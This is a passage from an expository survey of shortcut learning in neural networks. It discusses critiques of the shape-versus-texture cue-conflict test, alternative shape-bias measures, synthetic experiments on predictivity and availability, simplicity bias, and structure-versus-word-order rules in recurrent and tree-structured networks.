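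Some changes to the network have no such equivalent in the data. Top-K acts on the responses of learned filters, and the same pixels can produce strong responses in one network and weak ones in another. Gabor filters are an intermediate case. A bank with only one stripe width discards information, much as blur does, but Freeman notes that a rich enough set can preserve the essential information in an image. Such a set could hardly keep texture from reaching the later layers, so any effect on the network's preferences would have to come from making some features easier to extract than others.

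The filter's main practical advantage is that it is permanent. A fixed layer that blocks single-pixel clues keeps blocking them whatever data the network is trained on next, whereas VGG-16 stopped using everything it had learned from ordinary photographs once a better clue appeared. Lu and colleagues tested their networks on damaged, disguised and adversarial images but did not retrain them on data with a new shortcut, which would be the change most likely to remove a preference that comes only from training.

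## Whether the shape-bias score can be trusted

Most of the comparisons so far, from augmentations to simulated retinas, rely on the shape-bias score, which is computed from about 1,200 cue-conflict images. Since 2022, several teams have found faults in those images and built other tests. The new tests rank some networks quite differently, which affects how much of the preference we can attribute to architecture rather than data.

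### Faults in the cue-conflict test

Style transfer repaints the background as well as the object. An aeroplane in clock texture has clock texture all around it, and a convolutional network adds up evidence from every position, so the texture class starts with an advantage. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) describes this fault and two others. One is that the texture carries pieces of shape. A boat in chair texture contains contours of chairs, so a network that answers "chair" may be going by shape. The other is that the people tested by Geirhos and colleagues answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

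The textures are also hard to recognise. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* asked 22 people to name both cues in each image. They got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. Their strong preference for shape is less surprising if they often could not tell what the texture was.

Because the score is a ratio, it does not measure ability. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that manages 80% and 20%. The ratio can even rise while a network gets worse. When the same team stored the numbers inside several ResNets with fewer and fewer bits, accuracy on ImageNet fell but shape bias rose. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, use a corrected score:

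corrected shape bias = √[ shape ÷ (shape + texture) × shape ÷ all images ]

This gives the first network 25% and the second 80%.

The last fault is that the test restricts which answers count. An ImageNet network chooses among 1,000 classes, but the test allows only 16 broad categories. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", and rabbits are not on the list, the test counts "cat". Across a range of convolutional networks, the first choice among all classes matched the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%. With the short list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Most of the shape answers behind the published scores were therefore not the networks' first choices among all 1,000 classes.

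### Whitening the background

Psychologists test children for shape bias in another way. A child sees an object with a made-up name, then decides whether an object with the same shape or one with the same texture shares that name. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) adapted this procedure in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*. They covered the background of the cue-conflict images with white at six levels of opacity, from transparent to opaque, and gave each network an image, a shape match and a texture match. A trial counted as a shape decision if the network's internal representation of the first image was closer to that of the shape match than to that of the texture match, so the network did not have to classify anything.

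An ordinary ResNet-50 chose shape in about 2% of trials with the textured background and in slightly more than half with a white one. Vision transformers reached 70–80% with the white background. Doshi and colleagues later tested 86 networks on images with white backgrounds, using the corrected score, and found that scores consistently rose. For ordinary networks, the white background raised the score about as much as stylized training does on the original images.

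In the triplet test, however, even a ResNet-50 with random weights strongly preferred shape. Two images with the same silhouette in the same place share many pixels, which may be enough to make the network's descriptions of them similar. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore moved the objects to random positions, and every network still chose shape more often than not. They then combined 16 new shapes with 16 new textures. With these in random positions, the untrained ResNet-50 chose shape only about 50% of the time, and training on photographs made both the ResNet-50 and the transformers choose shape more often. Few other experiments include an architecture without any training data.

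Whether a network appears to prefer shape can depend heavily on the test. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* reports that a ResNet-50 trained with DINO, a method that needs no labels, has a shape bias of 16% on the standard test, below the ordinary network's 22%. But in the triplet test with white backgrounds, a DINO-trained ResNet-50 chose shape almost every time, more often than any other network tested.

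The background cannot explain the whole difference between people and networks, because people saw the same backgrounds and still classified the images by shape. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that the icons may have influenced people's choices, or that networks have more trouble separating an object from its background.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues avoid conflicts altogether. They weaken one cue in an ordinary photograph and measure how much accuracy is left:

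retained accuracy = accuracy with the cue weakened ÷ accuracy on the original images

Cutting a picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the tiles disrupts global shape, and using a 6×6 grid disrupts local shape as well. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges weakens texture, and converting the picture to grey removes colour. Twenty people and twelve networks classified 800 photographs in 16 categories. The people answered using buttons labelled with words instead of silhouettes.

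| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic recipe | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| ConvNeXt | 94% | 61% | 91% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% |

A low figure means the network depended on the missing cue. Disrupting local shape lowered the basic ResNet-50's figure far more than removing texture did, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape.

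That conclusion compares treatments of unequal strength. By the team's measurements, the smoothing filter leaves about half of the texture in a picture, whereas the 6×6 shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape. A stronger filter might have hurt the network more. Comparing different networks under the same treatment is safer, and those comparisons show a large effect of training. The modern recipe raised ResNet-50 from 28% to 62% with no change of architecture. EfficientNet, a convolutional network, retained only 24% although it had trained on 300 million extra photographs. Burgert and colleagues take this as a sign that architecture or limited capacity may still matter.

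The training recipes are another possible explanation. The eight networks that the team lists as trained with CutMix retained at least 44% of their accuracy when local shape was removed, while the four trained without it, including EfficientNet, retained 42% or less. CutMix may teach a network to use more of the picture, or its pasted rectangles may simply accustom the network to hard edges.

A control experiment suggests that the seams between shuffled patches affect accuracy. The team drew the seams of an 8×8 shuffle over an intact picture. The seams alone cut the basic ResNet-50 to 54% of its original accuracy, but left ConvNeXtV2, a newer version of ConvNeXt, with 91%. Full shuffling cut ResNet-50 to 7% and ConvNeXtV2 to 35%. Disrupted shape therefore accounts for most of the loss, but part of the difference between networks comes from how well they tolerate the seams.

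This method also measures something different from the original test. A network that can use either cue loses little accuracy when one is removed. Its retained accuracy therefore does not show which cue it would rely on if the two conflicted, and that preference is what matters for shortcuts.

### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

Because the method needs no special images, Burgert and colleagues could apply it outside everyday photography. They trained ResNet-50s on fifteen datasets, five each of photographs, medical images and satellite images, with only random crops and flips as augmentation.

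On photographs, disrupting local shape did the most harm, and smoothing texture did little. Medical networks depended more on colour, except with chest X-rays, which have none. Satellite networks depended less on local shape and lost a good deal of accuracy without texture or colour, which makes sense because fields and residential areas look much like textures from above.

All the networks had the same architecture, so the differences must come from the data and the smaller changes in training settings that went with it. Earlier training also had some effect. Networks for satellite images lost up to 20% less accuracy when texture or colour was missing if they had first been trained on ImageNet.

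Reliance on local shape also varies between ImageNet classes. A single ResNet-50 relied more on local shape than on texture for 88% of the 1,000 classes, but it relied unusually little on local shape for classes such as corn, zebra, guacamole and stone wall. The network seems to use whichever cue identifies the class.

Burgert and colleagues write that data properties "equally govern" how models see, alongside architecture. Their experiment used only one architecture, so it does not support "equally". They concede in their conclusion that nobody has systematically measured the separate contributions of architecture and training.

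### Testing shape and texture in separate images

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* proposes a replacement test, REFINED-BIAS, that shows shape and texture in separate images. It uses ten kinds of object that people know by their shape, such as hourglasses, and ten known by their surface, such as strawberries and cheetahs. To make a shape image, a program finds the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them so that no outline is left. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

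The score uses the network's full ranking of the ImageNet classes:

shape sensitivity = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ (1 ÷ *r*ᵢ)

*N* is the number of shape images, and *r*ᵢ is the rank of the correct class for image *i*. First place earns 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. Ranks of 1, 2 and 4 on three images would give (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) ÷ 3, or 0.58. Texture sensitivity is the same average over the texture images, and

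shape preference = shape sensitivity ÷ (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity)

The new test removes a contradiction in the earlier work. On cue-conflict images, higher accuracy was associated with a stronger texture preference when researchers varied ResNet-50's training recipe, but with a stronger shape preference when they varied the architecture. On the new images, higher accuracy is associated with a stronger shape preference in both comparisons. The scores of individual networks help explain the change.

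| Network | Shape bias, old test | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary recipe | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 21% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Shape-ResNet | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| BagNet-9 | 7% | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-152 | 29% | 0.64 | 0.52 |

Adversarial training gives ResNet-50 a high shape bias on the old test but makes it less accurate on ordinary photographs. The modern training recipe raises accuracy from 76.1% to 80.1% and leaves shape bias about the same. Because of networks like these, high accuracy was associated with a preference for texture. On the new images, the adversarially trained network is worse at shape than the ordinary one and the modern network is much better, so high accuracy is instead associated with better performance on shape.

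Shape-ResNet's shape sensitivity is clearly higher than the ordinary network's, even after it was trained on ordinary photographs again. The stylized images therefore left a lasting ability to use shape, though not a lasting preference for it. The old test had made it seem that the network lost everything it learned from those images.

The new test also warrants caution. The team validated it by checking that shape preference rises under training methods meant to encourage shape, but whether those methods do so is part of the dispute. Burgert and colleagues' method failed the same check, so the two replacements disagree. The result also depends on the choice of objects. With classes that lack a distinctive shape or texture, the expected effects were no longer statistically significant. And because the test never combines shape and texture cues in one image, its "shape preference" compares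 how well a network uses each cue separately. A network could use both equally well and still follow texture whenever they conflict.

### Rearranging the same patches

A network can recognise an outline drawing from one distinctive piece of contour, such as an ear. Doshi and colleagues wanted a test that a network can pass only by using the arrangement of the whole object. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures in which the same 16 square patches show, for example, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. The generator starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. At each step it computes one correction that makes the first arrangement more like a wolf and another that makes the second more like an elephant, and applies both together.

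The score is the share of pairs in which the network recognises both animals. With nine animals to choose from, guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 81, or 1.2%. Being insensitive to texture does not raise the score, because both pictures in a pair contain exactly the same patches.

Two ViT-B/16 transformers gave very different results. The one trained on labels classified 76.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly and recognised both animals in 23.6% of pairs. The one trained with SigLIP, which like CLIP matches images with captions, classified 75.0% of the photographs correctly and recognised both animals in 77.8% of pairs. Requiring both answers to be correct widens the gap somewhat. If a network's two answers were independent, those pair scores would correspond to about 49% and 88% of single pictures. The difference is still large for networks with similar accuracy and nearly the same architecture,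 though their training images differed as well as their objectives.

BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, which suggests that the seams between patches do not reveal the answer. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. Stylized training, adversarial training and the Top-K step all raise shape bias, but they had little or no effect on this score. *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023) had already questioned whether handling a change of style means using an object's overall structure. When Doshi and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture influenced a stylized ResNet-50, they found mostly small, highly textured fragments.

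The team also examined how the best transformers recognise both animals in a pair. DINOv2, a successor to DINO, trains a network to describe a small crop of a picture in the same way as a much larger view. One DINOv2 transformer recognised both animals in 61.1% of pairs. The researchers restricted attention in one layer at a time, so that each patch could use only neighbours one or two patches away. In the middle layers this sharply lowered the score, while allowing only more distant patches hardly changed it. The ViT-B/16 trained on labels depended less on distant patches, although its architecture allowed the same long-range attention, so training seems to have determined how much each network used it.

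Doshi and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters most, provided that the architecture can connect distant parts of an image. But one of their results gives architecture a larger role. They compared versions of the label-trained ViT-B/16 with different position codes. The version with the standard code, which gives each patch a learned label for its place, scored 23.6%. Versions with codes based on the relative positions of patches scored between 38.9% and 52.8%. That gain is roughly half the gain from SigLIP, though some of it may come from other differences between the versions.

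The pictures all show animals in black paint on grey, and the image generator limits how much they can vary. The first set was also small, at 72 pairs, but a later set of 1,440 pairs gave nearly the same ranking of the 86 networks, with a correlation of 0.99.

### Which earlier conclusions survive

The finding that data can change which cue a network uses holds up well, and it now has support from outside classification. *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (2026) studies a masked autoencoder, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of images. The researchers hid one arm of a cross. The network could either continue the nearby edge in a straight line or draw the missing arm to match the opposite one, and it drew something close to the arm. After 500 further passes through texture-like images, it continued the edge instead, with an error of 0.007 against the straight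 edge and 0.247 against the arm. The same amount of extra training on natural images did not reverse the preference.

The finding that a small receptive field limits a network's use of shape also holds up. BagNets do badly on cue-conflict images, outline drawings and rearranged patches, and a flaw in one set of images could not explain all three results.

The claim that training matters more than architecture has weaker support. Shape sensitivity ranges from 0.43 to 0.85 across 32 training recipes for ResNet-50, and from 0.05 to 0.69 across 14 convolutional architectures trained with random crops. Without adversarial training and the BagNets, the ranges narrow to 0.56 to 0.85 for recipes and 0.36 to 0.69 for architectures, but the architectures still vary more. On the older shape-bias score, the recipes vary more across the full set of networks, but the architectures vary more once adversarial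 training and the BagNets are excluded. The ranking therefore depends on both the score and the networks included.

Transformers' reputation for using shape is only partly supported. Burgert and colleagues found that a standard vision transformer retained about as much accuracy without local shape as a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe. However, *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that most of the transformers it tested can tell objects from background by shape, whether they were trained with labels, without labels or with captions. This fits the idea that attention helps models use shape, but does not establish it, because the study had no convolutional networks for comparison.

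The old score is still useful for describing what a network does when shape and texture disagree in a particular set of images. *The Shape of Events* (2026) uses it in this narrower way, reporting a shift of preference towards shape without claiming that the network has stopped relying on texture. But neither the old score nor its replacements can separate predictivity from availability, because nobody knows exactly how well shape and texture predict the labels in millions of photographs. Separating these two properties requires training data in which the experimenter sets the predictivity of each cue.

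## Synthetic data with two competing features

In synthetic data, an experimenter can set how well each feature predicts the label and how strongly it appears in the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann et al.) uses datasets with one shortcut feature and one core feature to measure how networks trade off predictive power against strength in the input.

### Setting predictivity and availability separately

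Predictivity can be measured exactly in these datasets, as the share of training examples for which a feature indicates the correct label. Availability, or how easily a given network can extract a feature, is harder to define. Defining it by how heavily the network uses the feature would be circular. Hermann and colleagues instead change properties of the input that they expect to affect availability, then check whether the network's preference changes accordingly.

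Each example has a label *y*, either −1 or +1, and two underlying numbers, *s* for the shortcut feature and *c* for the core feature:

*s* = *y* × μ(*s*) + noise

*c* = *y* × μ(*c*) + noise

The two noise terms are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of 0.6. The best guess at the label from one feature alone is that feature's sign. This guess is right more often when the class mean μ is further from zero, with a predictivity of 0.85 at μ = 1.036 and 0.90 at μ = 1.282.

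The network does not receive *s* and *c* directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

*x* = α(*s*) × *s* × *u* + α(*c*) × *c* × *v*

where *u* and *v* are random directions of length 1. The factor α is the feature's amplification. A second way to change availability is nesting, which passes a feature through several layers of a random nonlinear network before adding it to the input, so that the trained network has to undo those layers. Neither change affects how well the underlying feature predicts the label.

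After training, the researchers test the network on 900 combinations of *s* and *c*, spread evenly over a grid. They count how often its answer matches the sign of each feature. When both shares are at least one half, the score amounts to

reliance = 2 × (share matching *s* − share matching *c*)

A network that uses only the shortcut has a reliance score of 1, and one that uses only the core feature has a score of −1. Some reliance on the shortcut is sensible because the shortcut also carries information, so the shortcut bias is the network's reliance score minus that of a statistically optimal classifier. Suppose a network matches the shortcut on 80% of the grid and the core feature on 70%, while the optimal classifier matches them on 65% and 85%. Their reliance scores are 0.2 and −0.4, so the shortcut bias is 0.6.

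### When availability outweighs predictivity

When both features had a predictivity of 0.90, the networks preferred whichever was more amplified. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they preferred it even if it was less predictive than the core feature. They also preferred a shallowly nested feature to a deeply nested one.

Shortcut bias also depended on the network's structure. When the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, the bias grew with the number of layers. In a comparison that varied only the activation function, networks with ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, or tanh, which squeezes values into the range from −1 to 1, had a larger bias than a linear network, which has no nonlinear activation.

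A linear network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, however many layers it has, so it can cancel a tenfold amplification by using a weight one tenth as large. The optimal classifier in this comparison is also a weighted sum, and both minimise squared error, so a fully trained linear network should match it. The informative result is that networks with nonlinear steps do not match it.

Hermann and colleagues repeated the test with pictures of a circle and a square, whose colours depended on the values of the two features. When both were equally predictive, a ResNet-18 became more biased towards the circle as the circle grew. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network was biased towards it even if it was less predictive. Size may also help explain why backgrounds are such effective shortcuts, and why networks favour texture in cue-conflict images with texture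 all over the background.

Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto scenes of land or water, gave similar results. The type of bird indicated the label 99% of the time, and the researchers varied how well the background did. As the background became more predictive, the network made more mistakes on birds in the wrong setting, and the increase was much larger than for an optimal classifier. The researchers infer from this that the background is more available than the bird. They tested the idea by enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing its colour, and each change made the network rely more on the bird.

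### Why ReLU networks favour the amplified feature

A mathematical argument in the same study connects the preference to the network's nonlinearity:

1. A very wide network trained in small steps behaves much like a simpler method called kernel regression. It predicts the label of a new input from the labels of the training inputs, using a similarity score for each pair of inputs. This score, the neural tangent kernel, depends on the architecture.
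2. The network's output is a combination of certain basic patterns, called the eigenfunctions of the kernel. For a linear network on this dataset there is only one, which measures how far an input lies along the line joining the two class means.
3. A ReLU network has that pattern and a second one, which also depends on the angle between the input and the line.
4. Now amplify one feature slightly and compare the old and new outputs, ignoring any change in their overall size. With one pattern, only the size can change, so the linear network is indifferent to amplification. With two patterns, their mixture changes, and it can be more sensitive to one feature than to the other.

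The ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of α × μ, its amplification times its class mean. If the features are equally predictive, the network is more sensitive to the one with greater amplification. If the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85 and the core feature's is 0.90, the network is more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut's amplification is more than 1.282 ÷ 1.036, or about 1.24, times the core feature's.

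That figure illustrates the trade-off and is not a forecast for a real network. The proof assumes an infinitely wide two-layer network and replaces the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. It also assumes that the examples of each class lie very close to their mean. Taken literally, this last assumption would make both features almost perfectly predictive, because the classes would hardly overlap. The values of 0.85 and 0.90 apply to data with ordinary spread. The theorem also gives the direction of the preference but little idea of its size. The two sensitivities are equal up to the eighth derivative and first differ in the ninth.

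### Spread, variance and noise

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, challenge the assumption that each class has little spread. They study data that form clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land, with most examples in the clusters where the shortcut holds. For a linear network and clusters whose means are at right angles, the weight on the direction of a cluster has the magnitude

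*w* = *p* × *m* ÷ (*v* + *p* × *m*²)

where *p* is the cluster's share of the data, *m* is the distance of its mean from zero, and *v* is the average variance within clusters. Here is an invented example with *m* = 1:

| Variance within clusters | Weight for a cluster with 90% of the data | Weight for a cluster with 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.17 |

The size of a cluster hardly matters when the clusters are tight, but the larger cluster dominates when they are spread out, even though the network is linear. Lim and colleagues found the same pattern in a small ReLU network.

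This does not quite contradict the claim that linear networks are insensitive to availability. The shortcut gives the right answer in the larger cluster, so that cluster's size is closer to what Hermann and colleagues call predictivity. Their bias score subtracts the optimal classifier's reliance on the shortcut, so much of the weight on the shortcut would count as sensible use of a predictive feature. Their simulations also used data with ordinary spread, so the finding about linear networks does not rest on the theorem alone.

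Lim and colleagues also propose a way to measure availability in photographs. They compute the kernel's similarity score for every pair of training images and check whether images with the same value of a feature get high scores. On Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the shortcut scored higher on availability than the true label. However, they had chosen the shortcut labels by looking at the network's predictions, so the result shows that availability and preference go together, but not that availability comes first.

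A simpler clue to which feature a network will learn first is how much each feature makes the raw images differ. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) used handwritten digits coloured red or green. Colour matched the label for 90% of the images, and the digit matched it for all of them. Colour accounted for 25.43% of the variance in the images, and the division into low and high digits accounted for 16.61%. The network learned colour first, and the digit became dominant later.

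Adding random noise to the images increased the shortcut bias, whereas Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found that noise made networks rely less on texture and more on shape. The two results are compatible if noise most disrupts whichever feature is less robust to it. Noise disrupts fine texture, but a colour that covers the whole digit is harder to obscure. In the mathematical model, noise above a certain level hides a feature that contributes little variance, while a stronger feature remains detectable.

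Training on smaller batches of images reduced the bias. Li and colleagues explain this with a model in which training examples compete to strengthen either a "core" or a "shortcut" part of the network. The model assumes that these parts are largely separate, and the supporting evidence comes from one small network. Still, the effect of batch size shows that the optimizer can influence the preference even when the architecture and data stay the same.

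### Simple features against complex ones

In the main experiments with amplification, both features were equally simple, since a weighted sum of the inputs could recover either one. But some features can require a more complicated rule than others. Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn simple rules when more complicated ones would fit the data as well or better.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary between two classes. Its simplest feature is a number that is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one cut separates the classes. In a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate in five bands along a line, so separating them takes four cuts. Both features predict the label perfectly.

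To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled one kind of feature among the test examples and left the rest unchanged. Shuffling the simple feature reduced performance to chance. Shuffling all the complex features at once had no effect, even when there were 249 of them and only one simple feature. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy, so the complex features were not too hard to learn. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way.

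An image version stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. ResNet-50, GoogLeNet and two other convolutional networks relied entirely on the digit. Yet GoogLeNet could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

In these tests, a network could use the simple feature alone without losing accuracy on data like the training set. Shah and colleagues therefore ran another test in which the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature, which had seven bands, could give 100%. Fully connected networks still relied only on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples. They scored 98% or more on the training examples, so they had evidently memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning the more reliable rule. A search over learning rate, batch size and other optimizer settings did not solve the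 problem.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found a less extreme version of the same trade-off. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The first half contained an easy feature that a weighted sum could extract. The second half contained a harder feature based on exclusive or (whether two values differ), which no weighted sum can compute. The harder feature matched the label 90% of the time. A five-layer network relied on it when the easy feature predicted the label poorly, but had already switched to the easy feature when that one matched the label 80% of the time.

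These tests use small or artificial problems, partly because it is hard to say what counts as one feature in a photograph. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, define simplicity bias more generally and establish it for networks with one hidden layer.

### Which cue wins when all are perfect

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) compared architectures trained on images of simple figures that varied in colour, size, shape and orientation. In the training images, each of these four cues always indicated the correct one of three classes. The test images mixed the cues in every combination to show which one each network relied on.

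A fully connected network, a small ResNet and a vision transformer all relied on colour, with nearly 100% of their answers matching it. The ResNet relied on it slightly less and made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers removed colour as a clue, the networks relied on size instead. This order of preference was stable over ten random seeds. On photographs of faces, all three networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age.

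To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues estimated how complex each cue was by finding the smallest version of the ResNet that could memorise it. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even a version with 273,000 parameters could not memorise orientation. According to earlier theory, random weights are exponentially more likely to produce simple functions than complex ones, so training has many more ways to arrive at a rule based on colour.

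A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers first trained networks to use a single cue, then disturbed their weights and retrained them on images where all the cues agreed. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after large disturbances, while those that had used shape, size or orientation drifted towards colour.

The researchers suggest that the order depends only on the cues, not on the architecture. Agreement among three very different networks is good evidence that the choice between convolution and attention matters little here. But the researchers' measure of complexity comes from one family of networks, and all three networks share many components.

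Hermann and Lampinen also tested cases where two features predicted the label equally well, using AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. When the two features were colour and shape, colour was easier to recover from the network's internal outputs after training. When they were shape and texture, shape was easier to recover. In some cases, training made the other feature harder to recover, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

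In the second result, the networks favoured shape when shape and texture were equally predictive, although the same architectures tend to classify by texture when trained on ImageNet. This counts against the idea that convolution always makes texture more available, though the artificial textures may have been harder to extract than fur or bark. The test also measured what the networks represented, which does not always determine their answers.

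### Preferences before training

When two features predicted the label equally well, the one that trained networks favoured was already easier to recover before training. Hermann and Lampinen fed their images to networks with random weights and trained a linear classifier on the internal outputs. Colour was the easiest feature to recover, followed by shape and then texture, the same order as after training. Testing an untrained network may therefore be a way to predict which feature will win with little computation.

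In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested which parts of an architecture cause simplicity bias. They gave small networks random weights, computed the output at every point of a grid and measured how rapidly it varied. ReLU networks almost always produced smooth, simple functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activation functions, the networks produced much more complex functions as depth or weight size increased. Layer normalization (which rescales the values inside a layer) and residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) favoured simpler functions. The number of units per layer made no difference.

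These preferences carried over to trained networks. In one experiment, each image contained a handwritten digit and a band of colour, both of which predicted a numerical label. The researchers multiplied the input to each activation function by a constant. With a small constant, the network learned mainly colour. It learned the digit best with a medium constant, and its accuracy on the digit fell again with a large one. The data stayed the same throughout, so changing the network alone altered which feature it relied on.

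A bias towards complexity does not always help, however. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for simple functions over complex ones, and it was practically useless. The best setting matched the complexity of the rule the network had to learn. An engineer would therefore need to know something about the core feature to choose the architecture that favours it.

### Why availability has no separate shares

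For two equally predictive features, the effect of amplification can be set out as a crossed design:

| | Equal amplification | Shortcut amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Linear network | No bias | Little or no bias |
| ReLU network | No bias | Bias towards the shortcut |

The left-hand column follows from symmetry, because nothing distinguishes the two features. The right-hand column summarises the simulations by Hermann and colleagues. Amplifying the shortcut has almost no effect in a linear network, and switching to ReLU creates no bias when the features are equally amplified. The bias needs both changes, so the whole effect is an interaction between data and architecture and can't be divided into a percentage from each.

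The line between data and architecture can be arbitrary, as it was with blurred images and a blur layer. An engineer could make the shortcut ten times stronger in every image, which counts as changing the data, or add a fixed first layer that multiplies its strength by ten, which counts as changing the architecture.

Predictivity depends only on the data, while availability also depends on the network. The kernel measure uses similarities that the network computes between training images, and the test on untrained networks requires both a random network and the images. Colour is highly available to ordinary ReLU networks, but the experiment with activation functions shows that its availability depends on the network.

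## Sentence structure against word order in language models

Grammar offers another case of two rules that fit the same examples. To turn an English statement into a yes-or-no question, a speaker moves an auxiliary verb such as "does" or "don't" to the front, so "The zebra does chuckle" becomes "Does the zebra chuckle?" A learner who sees only this example could adopt either of two rules:

- **The structure rule:** move the main verb's auxiliary.
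- **The word-order rule:** move the first auxiliary in the sentence.

The two rules turn "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle" into different questions. The structure rule gives the correct question, "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?", while the word-order rule gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" To apply the structure rule, a learner has to work out which words belong to the subject and which verb is the main one, so sentence structure is the core feature here and word order is the shortcut.

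The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children must have an innate bias towards the structure rule, because they all learn it despite rarely hearing sentences that distinguish it from the word-order rule. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that such sentences make up less than 0.1% of speech to children. Some linguists think children do hear enough of them to learn the rule.

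In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) test neural networks on the same problem, using sentences from an artificial grammar with 75 words. A marker at the end of each input indicates whether to copy the statement or turn it into a question. In the training questions, the first auxiliary always belongs to the main verb, so both rules give the right answer. Sentences like the one about the zebras that don't dance appear in training only as statements to copy, but in the held-out test the network has to turn them into questions.

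The networks are usually scored by the share of these questions they begin with the main verb's auxiliary. Most of them began over 98% of the questions with one of the two auxiliaries, so a score near 100% indicates the structure rule and a score near 0% indicates the word-order rule.

### Networks built around a parse tree

McCoy and colleagues first tested recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and update a list of numbers, called the hidden state, after each word. One network encodes the input and another produces the output. Some versions added attention, which lets the second network use the hidden states from every input word instead of only the last. These hidden states are selected either by location alone or by both location and content. The table gives median scores over 100 random seeds for three kinds of recurrent network.

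| Recurrent network | No attention | Attention by location | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | did not learn the task | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

The training data were the same throughout, yet the scores ranged from 1% to 78%. Switching from location-based to content-based attention raised the simple network's score but sharply lowered the GRU's, so the effect of attention type depended on the type of network. Scores also varied with the seed, from 17% to 90% among simple networks with content-based attention.

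The researchers traced part of the difference between the GRU and the LSTM to the range of values each can store. A GRU keeps the values in its hidden state between −1 and 1, whereas the values in an LSTM's memory can grow without limit. This makes it easier for the LSTM to count words, and so to tell which auxiliary came first. Limiting the LSTM's memory in the same way raised its score with attention by location from 5% to 43%, and removing the limit from the GRU lowered its score from 78% to 54%.

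A network can score high on this test without having a general preference for structure. In a second task, the networks had to put "My zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The correct verb is "swims", which agrees with the subject, but a network that uses the nearest noun produces "swim". Every recurrent network that learned this task made the verb agree with the nearest noun, scoring 4% or less.

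The researchers then built a network whose connections follow each sentence's parse tree, a diagram of how words group into phrases. The network combines neighbouring words into phrases and phrases into a whole sentence, then reverses the process to produce the output. To test whether its behaviour came from the connections or from the information in the tree, they also gave an ordinary GRU the parse as brackets in the text, and gave the tree network incorrect trees that always branched to the right.

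| Network | Questions | Present tense |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 1% | 4% |
| GRU with the parse in brackets | 35% | 0% |
| Tree network with incorrect trees | 5% | 7% |
| Tree network with correct trees | 99% | 94% |

The tree network is one of the clearest cases of built-in structure determining which rule a network adopts. Neither the wiring nor the parse alone was enough to produce the bias toward sentence structure. Training could override this bias, since the tree network learned the word-order rule perfectly when the training questions required it.

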